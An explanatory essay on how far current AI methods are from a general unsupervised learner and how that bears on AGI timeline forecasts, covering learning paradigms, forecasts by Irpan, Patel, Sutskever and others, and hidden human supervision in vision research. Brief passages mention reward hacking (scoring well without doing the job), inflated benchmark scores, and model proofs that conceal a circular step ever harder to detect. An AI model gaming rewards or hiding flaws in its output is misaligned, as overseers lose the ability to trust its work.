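# Estimating how close AI is to a general unsupervised learner

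## What a general unsupervised learner is and why forecasts mention it

A general unsupervised learner is a hypothetical AI system that could learn almost any subject from raw experience, without human-made labels or tasks. It would need about as little data as a person does, and it would keep learning as new experience comes in. Some forecasters think the date of human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), depends on how far current methods are from such a system. Estimating that distance requires defining some basic terms, because researchers have used "unsupervised" to mean several different things.

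### The basic kinds of learning

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which use a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes these numbers until the outputs score well on some measure. The kinds of learning differ mainly in where that measure comes from. Suppose a developer has copied a million sentences from web pages, some of them about cats, and wants a program that can handle such text.

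In supervised learning, people first give each sentence a label, which is the right answer ("cat" or "not cat"). The program guesses the label, and the training software compares the guess with the human label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training succeeds if the program can also label new sentences correctly.

In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in unlabeled data. Clustering, a classic method, would sort the sentences into groups that share vocabulary. One group might consist mostly of sentences about cats, though the program would not label it that way.

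Self-supervised learning is the branch of unsupervised learning in which the labels come from the data itself. For example, training software hides the last word of "The cat drank the milk" and has the model predict it. The hidden word is the label, so no annotator has to write one. A million sentences provide many millions of such training examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the program acts and receives a score, called a reward. For example, it might write a sentence about a cat and get one point if a reader accepts it and none otherwise. The reward doesn't show what a better sentence would look like. Chess gives even less feedback, since the only reward is a win or a loss at the end of a long sequence of moves.

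The borders between these categories are disputed. In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild counts next-word prediction as supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the labels. He also finds a supervised problem in game-playing RL, where the program learns to predict how promising a position is and treats its own estimates from later in the game as the right answers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that supervised learning does not happen in nature at all, and noted in a 2025 podcast that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild concedes that no animal receives a set of labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct their own, with each new moment of experience correcting the prediction made just before it. For a forecaster, much of this is a dispute about words, because the forecast depends on how much work people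 have to put in. By that standard, self-supervised learning belongs with unsupervised learning.

### The next-word loss

The measure that training tries to reduce is called the loss. For next-word prediction it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next:

loss = −ln p(true word)

Suppose that after "The cat drank the" a model gives "water" a probability of 0.40, "milk" 0.25, and spreads the remaining 0.35 over every other word in its vocabulary. The correct word is "milk", so the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability of "milk" to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61, so the loss is large when the model had almost ruled out the correct word.

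Training averages this loss over a great many words. A procedure called gradient descent then finds the small change to the parameters that would reduce the average fastest, makes it, and repeats.

Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that loss. If a model gave two successive true words probabilities of 0.25 and 0.50, its average loss would be 1.04 and its perplexity 2.83, roughly the uncertainty of a random choice among 2.83 equally likely words. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the language model GPT-2, reported a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. The previous record was 99, and OpenAI estimated human perplexity at about 1 to 2. The corresponding losses are 2.15 for GPT-2, 4.60 for the previous record, and about 0 to 0.7 for people.

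OpenAI argued that lowering this number should teach a program more than word statistics, because varied text happens to contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a web page may quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model can predict the translation well only if it has learned some French.

### Four properties and four distances

"General unsupervised learner" has no standard definition. It helps to break the term into four properties, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

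The first is that the learner needs no human-made answers. These include labels, ratings, demonstrations, lists of practice tasks and hand-written reward functions. Unlabelled data can also carry human judgement. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept only web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma", a score based on other users' votes, so Reddit users had in effect selected the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, argues more generally that human supervision enters "unsupervised" models through the choice of data and learning objective.

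The second property is that the learner handles many kinds of data, such as text, images, sound, video and the results of its own physical actions, without people inventing a new method for each. Third, it needs about as little data as a person does. This is called sample efficiency, and it counts both the data needed to learn a new task and everything the learner took in beforehand. Fourth, it keeps improving with experience, without forgetting what it already knew.

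The gap between current methods and a general unsupervised learner therefore consists of four distances. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows why a single number would mislead. Before GPT-3, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) instead tested GPT-3 with in-context learning, in which the model receives only an instruction and between zero and about a hundred examples in its input, and its weights do not change. This was a large advance on the first distance and on the part of the third that concerns picking up a new task.

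GPT-3 remained far off on the rest, as its paper acknowledged. Brown and colleagues wrote that the model was trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the amount at 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also wrote that such models have no grounding in video or physical interaction. Continued learning was limited too, because the input had room for only 2,048 tokens and the weights stayed fixed, so the model kept nothing it had picked up from one input to the next. It was also unclear whether the model was learning anything new from its examples or recognising a task it had already met in training. Brown and colleagues thought this varied by task, with unscrambling words probably learned on the spot, whereas translation must have come from training.

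The four distances also have different units that can't be converted into one another. One could measure them in hours of annotation, kinds of data, words read per skill, and improvement per month of use. A robot that mastered a new kitchen in an afternoon, but only with an operator scoring every attempt, would be close to the target on data and far from it on human-made answers. So when a forecaster writes that unsupervised learning is improving, it helps to ask which of the four distances has shrunk.

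### From the cake slide to GPT-3

The best-known statement of the case for unsupervised learning is a slide of a cake that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, showed in a December 2016 keynote at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main annual conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The abstract of the talk, NIPS's *Predictive Learning*, states that almost all working systems relied on labels that people had prepared, and that the challenge of "the next several years" was to have machines learn from raw images, video and text.

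The picture rested on an argument about how much information each kind of learning provides. In the slides for *A Path to AI*, a talk he gave the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that a machine gets a few bits of feedback for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions in unsupervised learning, where it has to predict every part of its input from the other parts. The slide calls these millions "unreliable bits". LeCun took the argument for needing so many from Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so the brain has to set about 10^5 connections per second. Parents and teachers cannot supply corrections nearly that fast, so most of the information would have to come from the senses. The calculation assumes that experience, not the genome, has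 to set most of the connections, so it is better as a reason to expect a lot of unsupervised learning than as a measurement of how much there is.

Researchers in reinforcement learning objected to LeCun's comparison of their field to the cherry on a cake. A group at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture at the same conference a year later, along with a method that also gets a reward signal from failed attempts, by treating whatever happened as if it had been the goal. If rewards can be made that plentiful, LeCun's argument from the number of bits is somewhat weaker.

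People who built products raised a more practical objection. On 10 March 2017 Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, advised that rather than spend a month on an unsupervised problem, people should "just label some data for a week and train a classifier". This was good advice at the time. The deep-learning boom of the preceding years had relied on labelled data, above all ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and unsupervised learning had produced few successes. One was word2vec, a 2013 method from Google that learned useful representations of words from plain text.

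In February 2019, LeCun changed the label on the bulk of the cake in his analogy from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning. Synced reported that he told the audience the approach did not yet work well on video. He still used the revised cake in his slides that October, where he ranked the three kinds of learning by how much feedback they give (weak, medium or a lot) (LeCun, 2019).

GPT-2 came out in the same month as the new label. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. The abstract of the technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reports a test on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the more than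 127,000 training examples. GPT-2 was still not accurate enough for a product. A year later, the best fine-tuned systems were more than 35 points ahead on CoQA, and GPT-2 got only 4% on Natural Questions, another question-answering test.

GPT-3 applied the same idea with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues reported that it scored 81.5 on CoQA with an instruction alone, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, a quiz that it had to answer from memory, its few-shot score of 71.2% equalled or beat the best fine-tuned models under the same rule. It did badly on other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even so, for many language tasks, the alternative to Socher's week of labelling was now a few lines of instructions to a model that somebody else had already trained, rather than a month of research.

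### Irpan's three forecasts

Alex Irpan, who works on machine learning for robots, has published his AGI forecasts with his reasons for each change, so he is the clearest example of a forecaster who changes his dates because of progress in unsupervised learning. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) of economically valuable work. The last column of the table shows his rough guess at how much of the progress towards AGI comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms.

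| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Compute / algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 | 50 / 50 |
| August 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 | 65 / 35 |
| January 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 80 / 20 |

In the second of these, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) writes that unsupervised learning had been "obviously the right way" to learn and also "a complete waste of time" for anyone who wanted quick results. He had expected the need for labels to hold the whole field back. Models were growing by factors of ten, and larger models need more data. From two published studies of how data needs grow with model size, he concluded that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data. (The exponents he quotes give about 5.5 and 56.) Even at the low end of his range, a model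 a thousand times larger would need 64 times as many labels. More computers are easy to buy, but a person has to make the judgement that each label records. He thought rewards had the same problem, because in practice a person must check that the system hasn't found a way to score well without doing the job.

Unsupervised learning offered a way out, and it had improved "way faster" than he expected. He cited GPT-3 and several new methods for learning from unlabelled images (Momentum Contrast, SimCLR and Bootstrap Your Own Latent). He still didn't think unsupervised learning was good enough ("Definitely not. 100% not."), but it was closer than he had thought it would be. He moved his dates by years rather than decades, partly because he worried that the successes might not carry over from language to other data.

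Readers can't tell from Irpan's post how much of the shift is due to unsupervised learning, because he also gave other reasons for it. Improvements in research tools multiply, so ten separate 1.26x improvements combine into one of about 10x, and he thought this alone was worth "a few years". He had also come to expect more from computing power. He had been surprised so often that he widened the span between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He wrote that the particular years came from a gut feeling.

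By January 2024, Irpan had moved his 10% date forward to 2028, added a 25% chance by 2035, and left his other estimates unchanged. On unsupervised learning, he wrote that he saw no algorithmic advances large enough to affect his timelines: "It feels compute driven to me." He now said he had shortened his timelines in 2020 mostly because the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making existing models bigger might be enough for AGI, had begun to look serious.

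This explains why only the early dates moved in the last forecast. Irpan expects AGI fairly soon if scaling continues to work, and a long wait while the field finds new ideas if it stops working. Evidence for scaling makes the first case more likely but doesn't shorten the wait in the second. The 2015 forecast put 40 percentage points of probability between 2045 and 2050, or 8 points a year. The 2024 forecast is more spread out, with at most 2.5 points a year between any two consecutive dates he gives.

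Irpan still thought unsupervised learning mattered. In the same post he calls it the "dark matter" inside every large language model, and the best method anyone has for turning computing power and data into ability. Developers could spend so much on training because next-word prediction had removed the need to label the training text. Now that the obstacle he worried about before 2020 had shrunk, what remained to watch was the size of the computers. His main admission of error in 2024 is that he had expected it to be very hard to get a next-word predictor to follow a user's intent. It took a modest amount of supervised training on examples of instructions and good responses, after which a model of about 1.5 billion parameters outperformed an untuned one of 175 billion. Developers were therefore using people's answers again at the end of training, in much smaller numbers but with a large effect.

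The 2024 numbers predate the "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced late that year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, doubts about short timelines grew during 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Some newer forecasts start from a different kind of evidence. According to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures group first built its model on coding time horizons, which measure the length of the programming tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a human. The group wanted to predict when an AI would be so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than go without it. Such a system might still need far more data than a person and stop learning when its training ends. Irpan's definition of AGI also allows for this,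 because it refers to the work a system can do and not to how the system learned to do it.

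## Deciding how much a forecast should depend on the gap

Since Irpan's definition of AGI leaves open how a system learns, a forecaster has to decide how much the gap matters before measuring it. People who think it matters a great deal usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Most work requires people to learn things that no training data contains.
2. Current methods learn such things badly.
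3. Learning them well will take new ideas, and not just larger versions of current systems.
4. Nobody can predict well when new ideas will arrive.
5. So the date of human-level AI depends on the gap, and is hard to predict.

Only some definitions of AGI need the argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do out of the box from those based on what it can learn to do. OpenAI's definition, autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is the first kind. The AI researcher François Chollet's is the second, because he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. If AGI means an efficient learner, its date depends on the gap by definition. The argument matters for forecasts about the work itself, such as Irpan's.

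### Does most work require new learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues from experience in his own business that the gap matters. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, text-only jobs, but it bothered him more that they didn't get better. A human editor spends months learning what the audience likes and correcting small mistakes, whereas a model keeps the abilities it had when he first opened it. He says that writing ever longer instructions for it is like teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes.

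Models do learn a little within a session. When Patel rewrites a bad paragraph and tells the model what was wrong with it, the next suggestion is often good, but the model has lost all of this by the next session. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stalled, data on white-collar tasks is easy enough to collect that one should expect their automation within five years. Bricken sees a job as a set of tasks that a company can record and train on, whereas Patel thinks much of it is context that a worker builds up while doing it.

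Some work is rarely recorded. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as examples private psychotherapy sessions, closed-door negotiations, and obscure factory tools that nobody has filmed. Its author adds that work keeps changing, and uses the strategy game StarCraft II as an illustration. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level after copying human players and then playing itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, about 1/2,600 of AlphaStar's. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the few hundred Grandmasters in each region played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar had stopped learning.

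Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel online, thought that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding the models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match a human programmer given three hours for a task, which he thought was because they were poor at acting independently or simply confused. A person doesn't need months in a job to do three hours of programming, so a lack of on-the-job learning can't explain that failure. He also thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

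The premise is therefore much truer of some jobs than others. What Patel's editor learns is useful mainly to Patel, while a tax preparer follows written rules that are the same for thousands of businesses. Patel allows for this in his predictions. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

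### Do current methods learn badly?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means doing well on cases that differ from those in training. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. The same models did very well on difficult tests.

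Sutskever explains the contrast with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble a more extreme version of the first. He suspects that companies unintentionally make this worse by taking ideas for reinforcement-learning tasks from the public tests they want to score well on. If so, test scores overstate how well a model will do on work that nobody designed a test for.

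In the interview, Patel complains that models need far more examples than people do and, separately, that teaching them what one wants takes far more effort. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking and sharing code, without preparing a graded curriculum. These complaints correspond to two of the four distances, the amount of data and the need for human-made answers. Sutskever answers both by saying that people have a reliable internal sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices at once that their driving is shaky, and about ten hours of practice is enough. He says evolution may explain part of this, but people also learn mathematics and coding well, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

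Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety and brain algorithms at Astera, makes the more radical claim in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't learn to keep learning as people do by imitating them, even if it imitates them well and can take in a lot of text at once. He argues that evidence can only help a learner choose among the hypotheses it can represent, so a longer input won't help if the right hypothesis is far outside that set. He allows that engineers might write software that repeatedly gathers new data and retrains the model, but the learning would then come from that software rather than from imitation. He leaves open whether such a system is possible.

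Others share the concern. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning (the ability to build on earlier knowledge over time) as a big roadblock. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton and Sutskever both know the field very well, but they also run companies that will do better if the current approach stops producing progress.

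Greenblatt thinks the difference between how people and AIs learn is one of degree. He thinks that when a person at work notices that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's reaction or by looking at the result, their brain makes something like a reinforcement-learning update. An AI could do the same, but current ones learn less from each update, and their judgement of their own work becomes unreliable when they try hard to satisfy it. He thought they were improving in both respects.

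If Greenblatt is right, the gap should close gradually, and a forecaster can extrapolate from measurements of it. But if Byrnes is right, models could keep improving on those measurements without getting any closer to a system that learns as people do.

### Does better learning need new ideas?

The fullest argument that a forecast should depend on the gap comes from Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with another researcher, Abram. Tsvi thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A computer does not contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge by default. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested many designs by how capable a mind each one grew into. People have found few such ideas, and Tsvi sees no strong evidence that they have found most of what they need. He concludes that forecasters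 know little about the date and should spread their probability over a long period. He puts the chance that the AI companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%.

He thinks language models lack the ability to form concepts independently. A child, he says, works out what a chair is largely on its own and later learns the word for it, whereas a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. Abram partly agrees. A model can discuss category theory, a branch of mathematics, with him accurately and at length if he stays close to the textbooks, but it makes basic mistakes when he asks it to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way. Its proofs of new theorems tend to contain a step that assumes the conclusion, and newer versions have only made that step harder to find.

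Abram nevertheless put about 60% on AGI by 2030, mainly because developers had already changed their method twice when they needed to. A model that only predicts human text can't do better than the text people can produce in large amounts. For the chat models of 2022, developers added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The limit was then what people can recognise as good, rather than what they can write. For the reasoning models of 2024, developers added verifiable rewards, which a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests, so human judgement no longer sets the limit on those tasks. Abram expects more changes of this size.

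Someone at an earlier live debate compared this to whack-a-mole, where another problem appears each time one goes away. Abram was happy with the comparison, because a researcher trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as necessary. He also doubted that models' need for huge amounts of data was fundamental, partly because small models trained on as much text as a child encounters had learned language about as well as GPT-2. Tsvi was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was by then a very weak model.

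Abram's two examples are good evidence that companies can change course, but weaker evidence about learning, because both changes gave the model a new source of feedback and neither was meant to help it learn more from each training example. Tsvi has no list of the missing ideas, so he can't say how many there are. He also argues that when a model succeeds at something impressive, people should partly conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. That may be correct, but a forecaster of economic effects can ignore it, because a system without general intelligence can still do the tasks that turn out not to need it.

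### What does an unpredictable idea do to the date?

If new ideas are necessary and nobody can say when they will come, the forecast should be wide, but not necessarily late. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Its author puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%, and gives physical reasons as well as the shortage of data. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that increasing the reinforcement learning of language models again by the factor companies have already increased it would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Models also can't yet learn from video the way they learn from text, and the author considers this a research problem that more computing power won't fix.

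These are reasons to doubt that companies will reach AGI by making current systems bigger. A forecast of 0.1% also requires being almost certain that nobody will have the necessary ideas within seven years, and the author does not claim to know this. The author writes in a footnote about the video problem that "we have no idea when it will be solved", and concludes that the knowledge needed for AGI might come soon or might take much longer than 100 years. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 0.1% chance in seven years would put the median date of AGI about 4,850 years away. The median would be sooner if the yearly chance rose steeply later, but the author gives no reason to expect that.

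Sutskever also expects scaling to go some distance and then "peter out". But he predicts that in 5 to 20 years there will be a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result. He has in mind something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn any job. He points out that new ideas often need only modest computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. If that still holds, many groups could find the missing idea, which makes an early date more plausible.

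Patel gives even odds for 2032 because OpenAI had only just released the first GPT model seven years before his essay, so another seven years seemed long enough to find a way for models to learn on the job. He also expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop after about 2030. Developers have been increasing the computing power behind their largest models more than fourfold each year, and limits on chips, electricity and money will end this growth before long. Abram expects a similar drop. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to Patel that they agreed about almost everything except how long it would take to get AI that learns on the job.

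| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* author, in reply to Patel | AI that keeps learning on the job | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Sutskever, in conversation with Patel | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years from November 2025 |
| Abram, in debate with Tsvi | AGI | about 60% by 2030 |
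| Tsvi | AGI from the AI companies' current work | under 4% by 2030 |
| *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* | AGI | under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |

All six accept that current models learn less efficiently than people, yet they differ by a factor of several hundred. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether AI needs human-like learning at all and how fast somebody will find it.

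### Could broad training be enough?

One reply to the argument is that a model with broad enough training rarely gets input that contains anything truly new, and can work out whatever is new from the rest of the input. Abram says such a model could reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from any combination of facts people have already written down. Each person knows only a small part of the literature, so a model that reached this closure would already surpass any human expert on many questions.

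He thinks models might go further and find general rules that nobody has written down. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a model on example inputs and outputs of an unidentified Python function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Tsvi objects that the model already had the concepts it needed and only had to connect them to a new name.

When GPT-3 was the leading model, two forecasters tried to estimate how likely this was in an online exchange. They imagined a model that had become highly skilled at a broad set of language tests through unsupervised training alone. One thought there was about a 25% chance that the model would have done this by developing general intelligence. The other put the chance at 10 or 20%, and pointed out that even 25% would not be enough to determine a median date.

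There is now evidence on whether models can go beyond their training data. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay from November 2025, the trillions of words that language models had produced did not include one correct and new idea in any academic field. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if many of them do, the essay's claim no longer holds for mathematics.

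It is less clear how far this carries over to other work. Mathematics has a large written record, and a proof is right or wrong regardless of who reads it. Patel's editor has few past examples to learn from, and only Patel can say whether a clip suits his show. We also can't tell from the mathematics results how much data or computing power the model needed per discovery. The results make it more likely that broad training is enough for technical work, including some of the work of developing AI, but they provide little evidence about jobs in which the important facts are local to one workplace.

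Longer inputs might help with those jobs, since a model could in principle keep everything it has seen of Patel's show in its input. But software such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code periodically compressed long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would then undo hard-won improvements because the summaries had left out the reasons for them. Byrnes would expect similar problems even if the input could be unlimited in length.

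### Could AI research find the missing learner?

Another reply is that AI does need a better way to learn, but people won't have to find it. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will first become better than any human programmer. Research on algorithms would then speed up, AI would take over the rest of the research process, and innovations that seem likely to come in 2032 would come in 2028. Developers would start with a crude version of continual learning, retraining the model on new data from its work every week and later every day, and then replace this method with a better one. Almost all of the four-year difference between this forecast and Patel's comes from the disagreement over whether people will have to find the better way to learn.

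Greenblatt similarly expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Companies can make up for slow learning by building many practice tasks, using huge amounts of computing power, and copying each learned skill to every instance of the model. Abram adds that models don't need to be creative for this to work, because they can take over the laborious parts of research and give human researchers more time to think.

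Tsvi objects that a lack of spare time isn't what limits important ideas. He says that a typical researcher has no such ideas in a lifetime, that a lucky one has one, and that they come after a long struggle with a problem. He therefore doubts that AI will make the relevant research much more than twice as fast. He also thinks the companies are working on the wrong things, in which case working three times faster doesn't help. The Forum essay goes further and argues that research changes so constantly that a system that can't adapt from a little data can't do research at all.

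The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If it makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI did half of the work ten times faster, research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast, and if it did nine tenths of the work ten times faster, research would go 5.3 times as fast. If finding ideas takes half of the time and AI can't help with it, research can go at most twice as fast, no matter how fast everything else becomes. Tsvi's estimate makes sense on that assumption.

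The companies' own figures show that the share is growing quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If that 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate leaves out any help Claude gives with work it does not lead, and it treats a share of the work as a share of the time. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

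These figures contradict the Forum essay's claim that AI without efficient learning can't do research. They don't settle the disagreement with Tsvi, because they are about well-defined tasks within the companies' existing programmes, and he never denied that those would go faster. It would be better evidence if an AI system proposed a new way of learning and people adopted it.

### Could specialised systems do the work?

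Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues think generality is the wrong goal. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program plays far better. The paper relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. A system with limited resources will therefore do better on a few tasks if it concentrates on them.

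The gap still matters on this view, because Goldfeder and colleagues drop the demand that one system be good at everything but still want it to learn quickly. Their alternative goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful things that people can't do. They measure progress by how fast the system adapts to a new task. To reach this goal, they recommend self-supervised learning and world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change.

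An economic argument for specialised systems does make the gap less important. A company has to train each person separately, but it can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes. Suppose a model needs 2,500 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, and an hour of practice costs the same for both. If 2,500 copies then use the skill, the cost of practice per copy is the same as for one person. With a million copies, it is 400 times lower. Slow learning would therefore be affordable for tasks that many people do in the same way, such as processing insurance claims.

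The calculation fails if the practice material doesn't exist, if the work changes before the training has paid for itself, or if only one employer needs the skill. Sutskever expects competition to lead AI systems to specialise, as companies do, with one company's model best at litigation and another's at some other complicated field. But he assumes that each company starts with a system that can learn like a person and then invests in one area.

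### Choosing a weight

A forecaster can express all of this as a weight *w*, the probability that AGI requires a system that learns roughly as well as a person. Then

P(AGI by a given year) = w × P(such a learner by then) + (1 − w) × P(AGI by another route by then)

where each probability assumes that the corresponding case is true. Suppose that a new result raises the chance of such a learner by 2035 from 20% to 40%. A forecaster with a weight of 0.8 should raise the chance of AGI by that year by 16 percentage points, and one with a weight of 0.2 should raise it by only 4, if the result has no effect on the other route.

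The right weight depends heavily on the event being forecast. The weight is 1 for Sutskever's 15-year-old, because that system is defined by its ability to learn. It should be low for the AI coder in the AI Futures group's forecast, because there is a large written record of code, code can be tested automatically, and models already do a good deal of coding with their present way of learning.

Irpan's definition is in between, but probably closer to the high end. Its threshold is 95%, so jobs that depend on local and changing knowledge would be an obstacle if they made up more than 5% of economically valuable work. Patel thought in 2025 that such knowledge protected most white-collar jobs. Even if he was wrong about most of them, the rest could easily exceed 5% of that work. A 50% threshold would justify a much lower weight.

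Even a high weight doesn't make measurements of learning the best guide to the date. If *AI 2027* is right, an efficient learner will arrive soon after AI can do AI research, however far away it looks beforehand. A forecaster who finds that likely should pay more attention to how much research AI is doing, while one who agrees with Tsvi should look for progress in learning itself. Patel expects that progress to be visible in advance. Companies are quick to release whatever they have, so he expects a poor version of on-the-job learning to come out well before one that works as well as a person's.

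## Checking how much human supervision a method still uses

When a method uses no labels, a forecaster can easily underestimate its need for human-made answers, one of the four distances. To measure this need, the forecaster can go through the method from start to finish, note each point where people supplied information, and estimate how much the method depends on that information.

### What "unsupervised" means in practice

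In *Position*, Dong Lao urges vision researchers to say where the supervision in their methods comes from. Lao and three assistants checked all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, to see whether each method relied on an existing pretrained model. The share of methods that did so rose steadily. Much of this reliance was on a few families of models, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. An "unsupervised" method built on CLIP therefore benefits from people's descriptions of images even if it never uses a caption itself.

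Lao also had a language model scan all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025. The share on unsupervised or self-supervised learning rose from 10% in 2015 to 22% in 2021, then fell to 13% in 2025. Lao suggests three possible explanations for the decline: small-scale methods look weak beside those built on huge pretrained models, pretraining has become too ordinary to mention, and users don't care how a model learned. We can't tell from the counts which is right, so the decline isn't a reliable sign that the field has solved the problem or given up on it.

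Lao shows how training data can carry human supervision with the example of a Google image search for cups, where most handles point to the right. Tigers, too, appear in standard poses in the middle of the frame. A photographer has already picked out and centred the objects for any model that trains on such pictures. This matters for DINO, a family of self-supervised image models from Meta, whose ImageNet scores rose with more training images as long as the images were centred on objects, but dropped when the training data was more generic.

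The objective can contain human judgement too. In contrastive learning, software makes altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and trains the model to represent the copies similarly and other images differently. Whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences the model should ignore. Flipping a photograph of a cat does no harm, but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning. Some assumptions come from the physical world rather than from people. For example, some methods find objects by looking for things that move separately from their background.

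*Position* proposes that papers on label-free learning disclose six things:

- whether the method uses a pretrained model, which one, and roughly how much computing power went into it
- whether the method leaves that model fixed or adjusts it
- what data the pretrained model learned from
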